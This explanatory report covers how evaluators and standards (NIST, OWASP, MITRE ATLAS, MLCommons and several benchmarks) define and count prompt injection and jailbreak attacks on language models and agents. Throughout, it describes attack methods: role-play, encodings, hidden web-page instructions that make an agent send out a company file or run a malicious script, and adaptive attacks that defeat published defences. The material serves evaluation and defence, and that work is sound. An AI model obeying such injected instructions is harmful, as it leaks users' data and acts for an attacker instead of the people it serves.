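# Comparing AI safety test results when evaluators classify attacks differently

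## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the numbers evaluators report

Companies build and buy software based on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents. To test it, their testers send the model text written to make it break its rules or follow instructions from the wrong person, and they report how often this worked. Most of these attacks are called either prompt injections or jailbreaks. Evaluators define these terms differently and count successes in different ways, so readers can rarely compare their percentages directly.

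In an invented example, a buyer compares test reports for three assistants, each with a figure for "prompt injection". A red-teaming firm, which attacks systems at their owners' request, reports 4% for the first. The firm counted single attempts, most of them jailbreaks, against a finished product with its filters switched on. An academic benchmark gives 30% for the second. The researchers hid instructions in emails and web pages, tried ten times for each goal, and counted the goal as reached if any try worked. An audit organised according to a published standard gives 11% for the third. The auditors sent only typed jailbreaks, which the standard classifies as prompt injection, and the 11% is the drop in safe answers once the attacks began. Real evaluators differ in all these ways, so the 4% doesn't show that the first assistant is the safest.

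### The attacks and their names

In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction. The attack is direct when the user types the text. For example, a developer might build a translation service that pastes the user's words after an instruction to translate what follows into French. A user who asks for a pirate poem instead has a good chance of getting one, as Simon Willison (2025) explained in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*.

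An indirect injection comes from something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a file. *LLM01*, an early entry in the list of LLM security risks kept by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a CV containing an instruction to call the candidate excellent. A recruiter makes an ordinary request for a summary of the CV, and the model's summary praises the candidate.

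A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce something its safety rules forbid. For example, if an assistant's rules forbid swearing, a user might get it to swear by asking it to play a foul-mouthed parrot. Attackers use similar techniques to get more harmful output. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, published by Promptfoo, a maker of red-teaming tools, lists role-play, fictional framing, encoded text and working toward the forbidden output in small steps.

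Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post of 12 September 2022, and the name spread from there. Riley Goodside had posted examples of the attack the day before. Willison took the name from SQL injection, in which a careless program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs whatever the text contains. Willison (2025) credited the phrase to another Twitter user's post from May 2022. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in a 2023 paper, *Not what you've signed up for*. The term "jailbreak" is older than chatbots; phone owners used it for removing a manufacturer's restrictions.

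Prompt injection has lasted because language models lack the defence that works for databases, where programmers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the time. Respan (2026), a vendor that sells red-teaming, notes in its summary of OWASP's 2026 edition that there is still no clean equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents all reach the model as one stream of text.

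### Whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection

OWASP has described the relationship between jailbreaking and prompt injection differently in each edition of its list. The early entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defined it as "a form of prompt injection" that causes a model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. In the 2026 edition, according to Respan, a jailbreak is a subset of direct injection distinguished by the attacker's goal. Two audits can therefore both cite OWASP and still use different definitions.

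MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared benchmarks, also classifies jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe its approach to jailbreak testing in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They call jailbreaks "a special case of prompt injection", limited to evading safety policy. They also require that the user wrote the prompt, a condition that OWASP's 2025 text lacks.

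Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept using one term for the other. Under his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if the application's prompt joins trusted text from a developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. He describes jailbreaks as attacks on the safety filters built into the model itself. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as two techniques, either of which can help the other.

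The definitions agree on some cases and part on others:

| Case | OWASP, 2025 | Maple and colleagues | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes a translation app recite a poem | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| A user talks a bare chatbot, with no developer's prompt, into breaking a safety rule | Jailbreak, and so prompt injection | Jailbreak, and so prompt injection | Jailbreak only |
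| Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant leak a conversation | Prompt injection | Prompt injection, outside their test | Prompt injection |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant break a safety rule | Both | Prompt injection only, outside their test | Both |

Grouping prompt injection and jailbreaks together means a risk register needs one line instead of two, and it avoids arguments over borderline cases. Ariel Fogel (2025), in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, grants that the grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input. Maple and colleagues also benefit from having a narrow definition within the wider one, because it covers something they can test repeatably, a single typed message with no documents or tools involved.

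People who distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking want defences suited to each attack. Fogel, writing for the security firm Pillar, argues that a jailbreaker has to work against the model's training, using personas and encodings that leave a pattern a filter can learn. An indirect injection may look like the ordinary requests an email assistant handles, except that it comes from the wrong place, so a jailbreak filter could miss it. This is plausible, though Fogel gives no measured miss rate and Pillar sells protection against both attacks. OWASP concedes much of the practical point in its 2025 text, where it recommends safeguards in system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and input handling against prompt injection, and continual updates to the model's training against jailbreaks.

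Separate jailbreak and injection counts are more useful for comparing reports than a combined figure. A reader who knows the number of tests behind each count can combine them, but cannot split a combined figure without the evaluator's records. An assistant that resists typed jailbreaks but follows the injected instructions in every poisoned document could still get a respectable combined score if most of the tests were typed jailbreaks.

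### Hazard, attack and risk

Evaluators who agree on the names may still sort their results by different criteria. Maple and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often confuse. A hazard is a potential source of harm, defined by its content or outcome, such as violent crime or a privacy violation. An attack is the means of bringing about the hazard, such as a persona or an encoding. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity.

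A hazard taxonomy classifies harms, while an attack taxonomy classifies methods, though some attack taxonomies instead use the route the text takes or the attacker's goal. Harm and method are independent, because one method can serve many harms and many methods can lead to the same harm. The MLCommons jailbreak tests depend on this independence, since evaluators apply attacks to plain prompts that already have hazard labels and keep those labels afterward. Encoding a request about privacy, for example, doesn't change its hazard category.

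Test results can be arranged in a grid, with hazards down the side and attacks along the top. If one laboratory reports 20% for privacy violations after trying only role-play, and another reports 20% after trying only encoded text, their results belong in different cells of the same row. The matching figures are little evidence that the two models are equally robust. Maple and colleagues describe this difficulty with the earlier MLCommons benchmarks, whose users struggled to learn which kinds of manipulation a model resisted, or whether a failure under one hazard would recur under another.

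An attack test shows what happens when somebody attacks a system. Estimating risk also requires knowing how often attacks will happen and how much harm they would do, which depends on where the system runs and what it has access to. OWASP's 2026 ranking shows how much measures of risk can differ. According to Respan, the ranking gave a quarter of the weight to 6,639 classified incidents and the rest to a community vote. Prompt injection came first, although incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes the low count to teams defending against prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the incident counts cannot confirm it.

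### What lies behind a percentage

Evaluators usually report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of either attack goals or single attempts that succeeded. The evaluator has to state which. Suppose testers pursue 100 goals with ten tries at each, and 40 of the 1,000 tries work, spread over 30 of the goals. The rate is 4% by attempt and 30% by goal. These are the figures the buyer got from the firm and from the benchmark, so the difference in counting alone could explain the gap, even if the two assistants are equally weak.

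The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark reports a "resilience gap", the loss in safety performance between plain prompts and the same prompts under attack. A small gap is a good result only if the model did well on the plain prompts, since a model that already fails many of them has less room to get worse. Respan gives its customers a letter grade and a "resistance rate", for which higher is better. It warns that the rate "summarizes one run against one scope with one budget", a limitation that applies to every figure in this field.

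A person, a fixed rule or another model must decide whether each response counts as a successful attack. A fixed rule works well when success leaves a trace, such as an email that the assistant should never have sent. Harmful text is harder to judge. Respan's tool labels responses "refused", "partial" or "successful", so the reported success rate depends on how partial cases are counted. Judges can also be more accurate on some attacks than others. For example, a judge suited to plain English may treat an encoded answer as gibberish. Maple and colleagues thought this problem serious enough to withhold comparative results. They argue that a judge's average accuracy hides its weaknesses on particular kinds of attack.

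The attempt budget, which is the number of tries an attacker gets at each goal, can matter more than anything else in the report. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises an October 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against one defence rose from 8% with fixed, pre-written attacks to 100% with automated adaptive ones, and participants in a 500-person competition beat all 12 defences. These attackers had more tries, but they also learned from each failure. To be useful, a statement of the budget therefore needs to include whether the attacker could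 adapt as well as the number of tries allowed.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can do and wants, and what counts as success. Maple and colleagues assume an outside user who sends one message in English and has no access to the model's internals. They leave out longer conversations, documents containing injected instructions, and tampering with training. A model could do very well under those assumptions and still follow malicious instructions in a web page it reads.

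The last factor is the system under test, meaning the exact model, settings, tools and filters that the testers attacked. One model can get quite different scores in two products because one vendor put a filter in front of it and the other gave it access to a mailbox. Respan tests the agent its customer has deployed, including its prompt, document search and tools, while many academic tests cover the model alone. Readers can't tell from a model's name which kind of system the testers attacked.

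### The order of work

A comparison starts with reading each scheme's definitions, checking its edition, and noting what it leaves out. The buyer would then learn that the auditors' "prompt injection" category contained no indirect attacks.

Next the buyer makes a crosswalk, a table showing how each category in one scheme relates to those in another. This comes before any arithmetic because it may show that the results can't be compared. The benchmark's poisoned emails and the auditors' typed jailbreaks have no attack in common, so correcting the scoring can't make their results comparable. Where categories do overlap, the buyer then checks what each evaluator counted, who or what judged it, and how many tries the attacker had.

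The remaining figures may still need adjusting for the attack mix, which is the proportion of each kind of attack in a test. Maple and colleagues point out that a model can seem to improve between two rounds of testing only because the attacks changed. If both reports give results for each category, the buyer can reweight them to a common mix.

If an evaluator published only a total, or the categories never overlapped, the buyer has to re-test but may not need to repeat everything. The evaluators can all run the same fixed set of attacks, called an anchor set, against each assistant with the same budget and judge, then use the shared results to link their other results.

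## Reading a standards body's categories

Evaluators can take a published set of categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), OWASP, or MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government and keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. Each scheme supplies names and numbers for labelling attacks, but evaluators choose which attacks to run. The same attack gets a different label under each scheme.

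A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company gives an AI agent access to its files and the web, and an employee asks the agent to research a supplier. The supplier's web page contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to send a certain file to an outside address. The agent reads the page and sends the file.

### NIST's 2025 taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the latest final edition of NIST's taxonomy, numbered AI 100-2 E2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. It divides attacks on generative systems first by goal and then by the access the attacker needs.

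An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (an availability breakdown), make it serve the attacker's goals (an integrity violation), or obtain restricted information (a privacy compromise). For generative systems, the standards body adds a fourth category, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

Direct and indirect attacks differ in what the attacker has access to. Someone with "query access" can send prompts to the model, which is enough for a direct attack. Someone with "resource control" can change a web page or document that the model will read later, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. The wording of an attack doesn't affect its category, so the same sentence could be used in either.

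The edition opens with an index that gives most types of attack a number. Direct attacks have NISTAML.018 and indirect prompt injection has NISTAML.015. Cisco, which employs the report's co-author Hyrum Anderson, said in a blog post that the index makes it easier for other documents to refer to a technique. The numbers do help, but they don't always identify the attacker's goal, since NISTAML.015 appears under availability, integrity and privacy. NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017 appear in the text beside ways of disrupting a service by indirect injection but are missing from the index.

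Many of the methods have no number of their own. Vassilev and colleagues describe role-play, encoded text, translation into less common languages, long conversations that escalate gradually, and automated searches for wording that works. A tester who tried only role-play and a tester who tried everything on the list can both cite NISTAML.018.

NIST's taxonomy has no separate number for jailbreaks. An earlier edition put them under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The 2025 edition covers both under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks". It reserves "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's text is combined with instructions from someone the system trusts more, such as the developer. But the index still labels NISTAML.018 "Prompt Injection". If a user jailbreaks a bare chatbot, the attack gets that number without meeting the glossary's definition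 of prompt injection.

An evaluator can approximate a jailbreak label by citing NISTAML.018 together with NISTAML.04, the number for misuse, because direct attacks are the only entry under misuse. A jailbreak carried by a web page is harder to classify because the glossary limits jailbreaks to direct attacks, but the chapter on indirect injection includes jailbreaking among its techniques.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out particular kinds of misuse because, they say, attackers often use the same techniques for all of them. A reader who wants to know whether a model gave out dangerous chemistry or private addresses therefore needs a separate hazard taxonomy. They also exclude failures that happen without an attacker, and they don't recommend how much risk to accept. They cover agents only in a short section, where they describe research on agent security as in its early stages.

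### The 2026 draft and the change from "AI" to "SI"

NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues (2026) keep the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* and still classify attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The emphasis has moved to agents. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, with a new index for those attacks alongside the general one.

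This should help with cases like the supplier's web page, where the damage came from the agent's ability to send files. It also means evaluators will soon have two editions to cite. NIST may rename or renumber entries after the comments, so a report that uses the draft's numbers should give the draft's date. The 2025 numbers are safer for a test that has to stay comparable over the next year.

The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". On its web page *Super intelligence*, NIST attributes the change to Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and says it is updating its communications to use the term. NIST also notes that many of its earlier publications use "artificial intelligence" as the related term. Anyone searching NIST's publications for attack categories now has to try both terms.

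NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines super intelligence (SI) agents as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously toward a specified goal. NIST's 2025 glossary defined an ordinary agent in nearly the same words, so a buyer who finds "SI agent" in a report should not take it as a claim about how capable the product is.

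The joint paper introduces one category that could mislead a reader comparing reports. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions directed by an "adversarial source". The agent that sent out the file was following an attacker's instruction, so its action doesn't count. A vendor could therefore truthfully report no control incidents for a year in which attackers used web pages to hijack its agents every week.

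### The OWASP lists

OWASP ranks risks to applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten entries for 2026. The first three are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other seven are supplier risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which applications store text for searching), and careless handling of the model's output.

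These entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is something that happens to the model's input, while sensitive information disclosure is a result. Excessive agency is a design weakness in which the developer gives a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. One incident can involve all three, so an evaluator who adds up findings across the list may count it three times.

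The entry numbers are also ranks, and they change between editions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in 2026, and unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources, rose from tenth to sixth. "LLM06" therefore means excessive agency in a report using the 2025 list and unbounded consumption in one using the 2026 list. Prompt injection has kept the number LLM01, but the category's contents have changed.

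OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection covers direct injections, indirect injections and jailbreaks. OWASP counts an injection as direct whenever the user's own input causes it, even by accident, whereas NIST's taxonomy requires an attacker.

The two schemes can differ on something as ordinary as copying and pasting. Suppose an employee pastes a supplier's email into a chatbot without noticing an instruction buried in it. Under OWASP's 2025 wording, this appears to be a direct injection, though the user did not intend it. NIST's definitions support either label, because the attacker is a third party, as in an indirect injection, but the text arrives as the user's input, as in a direct one. An evaluator who tests this case has to state which category it was counted under.

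The 2026 entry is broader. Eric (2026) checked OWASP's repository on 9 August and described the entry in *第二週回顧* ("Week two review"), a post on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. By this account, LLM01:2026 covers typed input, retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, video and context that persists over time. It also classifies attacks by how they arrive (delivery), how they spread (propagation) and how the attacker disguises them (encoding), among other axes. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, also describes a wider scope, including attacks across different media, persistence in memory and the damage an injected agent can do.

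Attacks are easier to compare when evaluators classify them on separate axes instead of choosing from a single list of types. For an encoded instruction in a web page, an evaluator can record both the delivery method and the encoding, whereas a single list would force a choice between them. But this helps the reader only if the evaluator reports those values. "LLM01:2026" alone gives less information than "LLM01:2025, indirect", and it may cover a wider variety of attacks.

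OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which Lumenova AI (2026), another vendor, dates to December 2025. The list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and identity abuse, according to Vectra AI's *Agentic AI security explained*. Agent goal hijacking is first, numbered ASI01.

According to Respan, OWASP's LLM list applies while the model is one component inside an application, and its agentic list applies once the model has tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream effects. Many real incidents fall on the boundary, and OWASP recommends reading both lists. That is sensible advice for a security team, but it lets evaluators put the same finding in either list. Two vendors could test identical agents with identical web pages, and only one might report anything under "prompt injection".

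Each OWASP list has ten places, so it omits risks that didn't make the top ten. OWASP's agentic categories are also likely to change. In the document for AIVSS, its system for scoring agentic risks, OWASP calls the core risks an "initial list" that will need updates and expansions.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders break into computer networks. Both divide an attack into steps. A tactic is what the attacker wants from a step, such as a way into the system, and a technique is how they get it. Version 5.4.0 (February 2026) had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques, according to an entry in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

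Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051. MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences that reproduces the ATLAS definitions, gives it three forms:

- **Direct (AML.T0051.000).** The attacker is a user of the model. As MITRE D3FEND's *Direct* explains, the attacker may want a foothold in the system or may want to misuse the model, for instance to generate harmful content.
- **Indirect (AML.T0051.001).** The instruction arrives through a separate channel. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* gives text or multimedia pulled from databases or websites as examples.
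- **Triggered (AML.T0051.002).** A user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection. These attacks often target agents, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Triggered*, and the malicious text may already be waiting somewhere in that environment.

Neither NIST's 2025 index nor OWASP's 2025 entry lists triggered injections separately, and testers could easily miss them. A tester might plant an instruction, give the agent a task and see no effect in the reply. The same instruction might work the next morning, when the agent starts tidying the mailbox on schedule.

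Jailbreaking has its own technique, AML.T0054, which CIRCL summarises as using injection to make the model ignore its guardrails. The separate number makes it easier to count jailbreaks on their own than with NIST's or OWASP's categories. It doesn't prevent double counting, though, because the direct form of AML.T0051 also covers users who want harmful content. One evaluator may file a typed role-play attack under AML.T0051.000, another under AML.T0054 and a third under both. A reader needs to know which rule each evaluator followed before comparing counts for either technique.

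ATLAS entries come with case studies, which show that an attack is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, includes a case close to the example. In February 2026, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated a web page whose hidden instruction made OpenClaw, an AI agent, silently run a malicious script. The entry files the case under the indirect form and classes it as an exercise, so it does not record a criminal incident. Security firms also use the numbers for real events. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), for example, maps both incidents and research cases to MITRE's techniques.

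ATLAS labels, like NIST's, don't record the hazard. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS and OWASP for neglecting the links between attacks and harmful content, and for their limited treatment of agents and the system's life cycle. Cisco was presenting a framework of its own, and OWASP's agentic list and its wider 2026 entry partly address the complaint about agents. The complaint about content still applies to comparisons of jailbreak results, because the label "AML.T0054" is the same whether the model swore or explained how to make a weapon.

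### ISO/IEC and ETSI

Formal standards bodies offer less to cite. In slides for a 2026 summit of the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff lists four AI standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC: 23894 on risk management, 42001 on management systems, 42005 on impact assessment, and 42006 on the bodies that certify management systems. A company can follow all four without adopting any particular way of separating jailbreaks from prompt injections. Schlenoff also states that "no consensus standards yet exist for agents".

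ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems. Like the ISO/IEC management standards, they cover what an organisation should do to protect a system, so an evaluator can't use them in place of an attack taxonomy. If a vendor answers a question about prompt injection with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the buyer learns something about how the vendor manages AI but not which attacks anyone ran.

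### The hidden web page under each scheme

Under NIST's 2025 edition, the attack on the company's agent is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controlled a web page and never typed to the agent. It is also a privacy compromise, because the attacker stole the file. The closest entry is "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), where Vassilev and colleagues describe an injection that makes a model send a user's uploaded data to a web address the attacker controls.

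Another evaluator could reasonably file the case as an integrity violation. The same publication lists hijacking an agent to perform an attacker's task under integrity, and describes some attacks as a blend of integrity and privacy. If one report counts all its hijacked agents under integrity and another counts the file thefts under privacy, their totals for each goal will differ even when the agents behaved identically.

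Under the OWASP lists, the injection is LLM01 in both years and the loss of the file is LLM02, sensitive information disclosure. If the agent never needed permission to send files outside the company, excessive agency applies too. The agent has tools, so the agentic list also covers the case, with ASI01 as the main label.

In ATLAS, the indirect form fits best because its definition mentions text from websites. The triggered form would fit better if the attacker had planted the instruction inside the company's systems to take effect when an event occurred. Either label covers only the injection, so the later step of sending the file needs its own label.

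| Scheme | How the attack got in | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources, under privacy; or an integrity violation |
| OWASP LLM list, 2025 | LLM01:2025, indirect | LLM02:2025, sensitive information disclosure |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | LLM01:2026, delivered in retrieved content | LLM02:2026, sensitive information disclosure |
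| OWASP agentic list | ASI01, agent goal hijacking | Possibly tool misuse as well |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect | A separate technique for sending out the file |

Evaluators who report only the middle column leave out information that a buyer needs. An injection that makes an agent add a silly sentence to its summary would get almost the same entries in that column as one that steals a company file. Security teams already treat prompt injection and data theft separately. Intrinsec, for instance, has a response plan for each when it is suspected, and an injection that steals a file would call for both.

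### What "tested against" establishes

A vendor's claim to have tested an assistant "against NISTAML.015" or "against the OWASP Top 10" means only that someone ran at least one attack they thought fitted the description. NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and ATLAS set no minimum number of attacks and no pass mark. Vassilev and colleagues say their guidance is voluntary and establishes no legal standard, so nobody can fail it the way a product can fail an electrical safety test.

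Attacks in the same category can have very different success rates. In a small experiment, Eric tested a locally run model, Gemma 4, as a summariser with a confidential note among its inputs. The test used nine kinds of attack, with five runs each, including typed requests, an instruction in a separate note, encoded text and instructions inside images. All nine fall within the scope of LLM01:2026. An attack that framed the request as hypothetical succeeded in three of its five runs, and the other eight kinds never succeeded. A tester who used only those eight could have reported complete resistance to LLM01:2026.

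As Eric warns, five runs are too few to estimate a success rate. The planted note never worked, but the summariser had no tools or network access, so this result doesn't show that the same model would be safe with a browser or an email account.

Test results also go out of date. Vassilev and colleagues point out that evaluations measure weaknesses at a particular moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find. They also say that results from different papers on defences against attacks on machine learning in general are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026). A claim to have tested a system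 against a category should therefore give the test date and the system's version.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice in 2026 is to assume that injections will eventually get through, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. For the company's agent, that could mean software outside the model that blocks files from going to unknown addresses. An auditor can check such a block directly. If it works, it also protects the file against injections that no tester thought to try, which a good score under any of these labels does not guarantee.

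The labels are more reliable for finding gaps. If a report cites only AML.T0051.000, the evaluator has not claimed to test instructions hidden in web pages or documents, and a buyer whose agent browses the web knows to ask for that test. This works only if the evaluator cites the most specific entry available and its edition. "Tested against prompt injection (OWASP)" could describe almost any prompt injection test. "Tested against NISTAML.015 in the 2025 edition, using instructions in web pages, with the theft of files as the goal" omits the success rate and the number of attempts allowed, but it is specific enough for another evaluator to run the same kind of attack.

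## Reading a benchmark's categories

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers run on many models to compare them. Its designers choose which kinds of attack to include, and that choice influences every score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with several kinds of jailbreak. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average. Encodings, small changes of wording and blunt commands to ignore the rules each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The same eight models would have looked more than twice as weak on a benchmark with only role-play and template attacks as on one with only encodings.

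An overall score averages results over the attacks the designers chose to include. A reader needs to know what criterion the benchmark uses to sort attacks, which attacks are in each category, and which have no category.

### Five benchmarks from 2024

Five benchmarks from 2024 still appear often in reports and papers. None of them sorts its tests mainly by attack method.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours. Its designers sorted them by subject, such as cybercrime, and by form, such as a plain request or one with a background text attached. They listed the attacks separately, and Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count 18 attack methods and 32 models in HarmBench's experiments. HarmBench is still one of the five tests in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected the leaderboard's scores in November 2025, HarmBench results ranged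 from 0.98 for GPT-5 to 0.40 for Grok-4, with 1 the safest. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 across all five tests because it scored at least 0.92 on each of the others.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies, and a public collection of jailbreak prompts. Because the prompts are public, others can repeat the tests, but developers can also train on them. Maple and colleagues warn in the v1.0 paper that such training can raise a score without making the model more robust. A good result from a recent model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same result was in 2024.

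StrongREJECT sorts 313 forbidden requests into six categories of harm. Researchers now cite it mainly for its scoring, which is based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. Its designers argued that a yes-or-no count of refusals overstates the success of attacks that avoid a refusal but get nothing useful.

InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect prompt injection against agents. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, divided by whether the attacker wants to harm the user directly or steal private data. AgentDojo has 629 security tests in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. Maple and colleagues' 2026 review of related work covers AgentDojo and WASP but not InjecAgent. WASP is a newer benchmark for web agents that distinguishes between diverting an agent from its task and achieving the attacker's goal.

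A HarmBench score and an AgentDojo score measure resistance to different attacks, even when reports call both "adversarial robustness". Combined indexes make this difference harder to see. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. The index also rewards models for answering harmless requests, so a model could score higher without getting better at resisting attacks.

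### MLCommons before its taxonomy

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. For text-only systems, it measured a baseline with 1,200 plain prompts in twelve hazard categories, then tested attacked versions of those prompts. Across text and image tests, MLCommons found that none of 39 models matched its own safety rating under attack. Text-only systems lost 19.8 percentage points on average. The results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, leaves out the systems' names, so buyers cannot look up a product.

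The attack categories were loosely defined. The MLCommons paper describes template-based, encoding-based and optimisation-based attacks, while an MLCommons question-and-answer page about the same release lists role-play, misdirection, encodings and cross-language attacks. The paper's three categories also overlap. An encoded prompt found by automated search is encoding-based because of what it looks like and optimisation-based because of how the attacker found it.

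### The four branches of version 0.7

MLCommons published version 0.7 on 16 February 2026 to fix this. It consists of a taxonomy and a method for building tests from it, and MLCommons (2026) stated plainly in the announcement that it was not a benchmark release. In the accompanying paper, Maple and colleagues sort jailbreaks by what the attacker does to a single prompt to get it past the model's safety rules. The tree has four branches, and each divides into two categories:

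| Branch | What the attacker does | Its two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | Plain edits to one prompt; reusable changes that work on many prompts or models |
| Encoding abuse | Hides or repackages the request in another format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas, such as structured data around the request |
| Overt carriers | Openly gives the model a reason to drop its rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
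| Composition and ordering | Arranges the parts of a prompt so that the harmful part gets through | Harmless-looking framing; assembly from fragments |

The eight categories divide further into 17 "leaves", the most specific labels. Plain edits, for example, split into local rewording and changes to characters, such as misspellings and look-alike letters. Character changes can defeat a filter that searches for particular words, while rewording can defeat a simple classifier that has learned particular phrases. A developer who sees failures in only one of these leaves therefore has a clue about which defence to repair.

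To build the tree, Maple and colleagues collected attacks from research databases and public GitHub lists, covering 2015 to 2025. They drafted the branches, sorted the attacks into them, and revised the draft wherever an attack fitted two leaves or none. They stopped when every attack fitted exactly one leaf and no branch needed splitting or merging. If an attack spread too fast for the research literature to cover, they could include it based on press coverage or security advisories.

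This procedure gives an auditor a reason for every category, but it can't show how often attackers use each method, since the collection reflects what people published. The prevalence figures that Maple and colleagues attach to the categories also describe the collected literature.

### Six requirements and one leaf per prompt

Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy that testers can build a benchmark on:

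1. It covers only manipulation of a single prompt. If a test also includes poisoned training data or faulty tools, nobody can tell which of them caused a failure.
2. Its top level describes methods. A category such as "policy evasion" would put encodings and rewording together.
3. Each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf. A prompt in two categories inflates the apparent coverage.
4. Each branch divides by one criterion. If a level mixes intent, format and strategy, new attacks will fit in several places.
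5. Each category contains attacks that testers can actually run. An abstract label such as "indirect reasoning abuse" gives them nothing to test.
6. The tree covers the main families of attack. A benchmark made of role-play alone would miss most of them.

They then checked eight earlier schemes against the list, and only their own taxonomy met all six requirements. This is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements for the kind of test they wanted to build. The comparison is good evidence that the older schemes don't suit that purpose, but it doesn't show that they describe attacks less well.

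The third requirement, that testers label each prompt by its dominant technique, has the largest effect on results. A persona with a couple of misspelt words would count as role-play if the persona contributed most to the attack. The category counts then add up to the total, and two laboratories that follow the rule can compare their figures for a category. Maple and colleagues leave out prompts in which no technique clearly dominates.

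Attacks that mix techniques may be common. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues took 1,364 conversations from a red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome and labelled each with every family of technique they found in it. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, or about 1.7 per conversation. This overstates how often a single prompt mixes techniques, because some attackers spread theirs over several messages. Even so, a benchmark without mixtures probably omits much of what people try.

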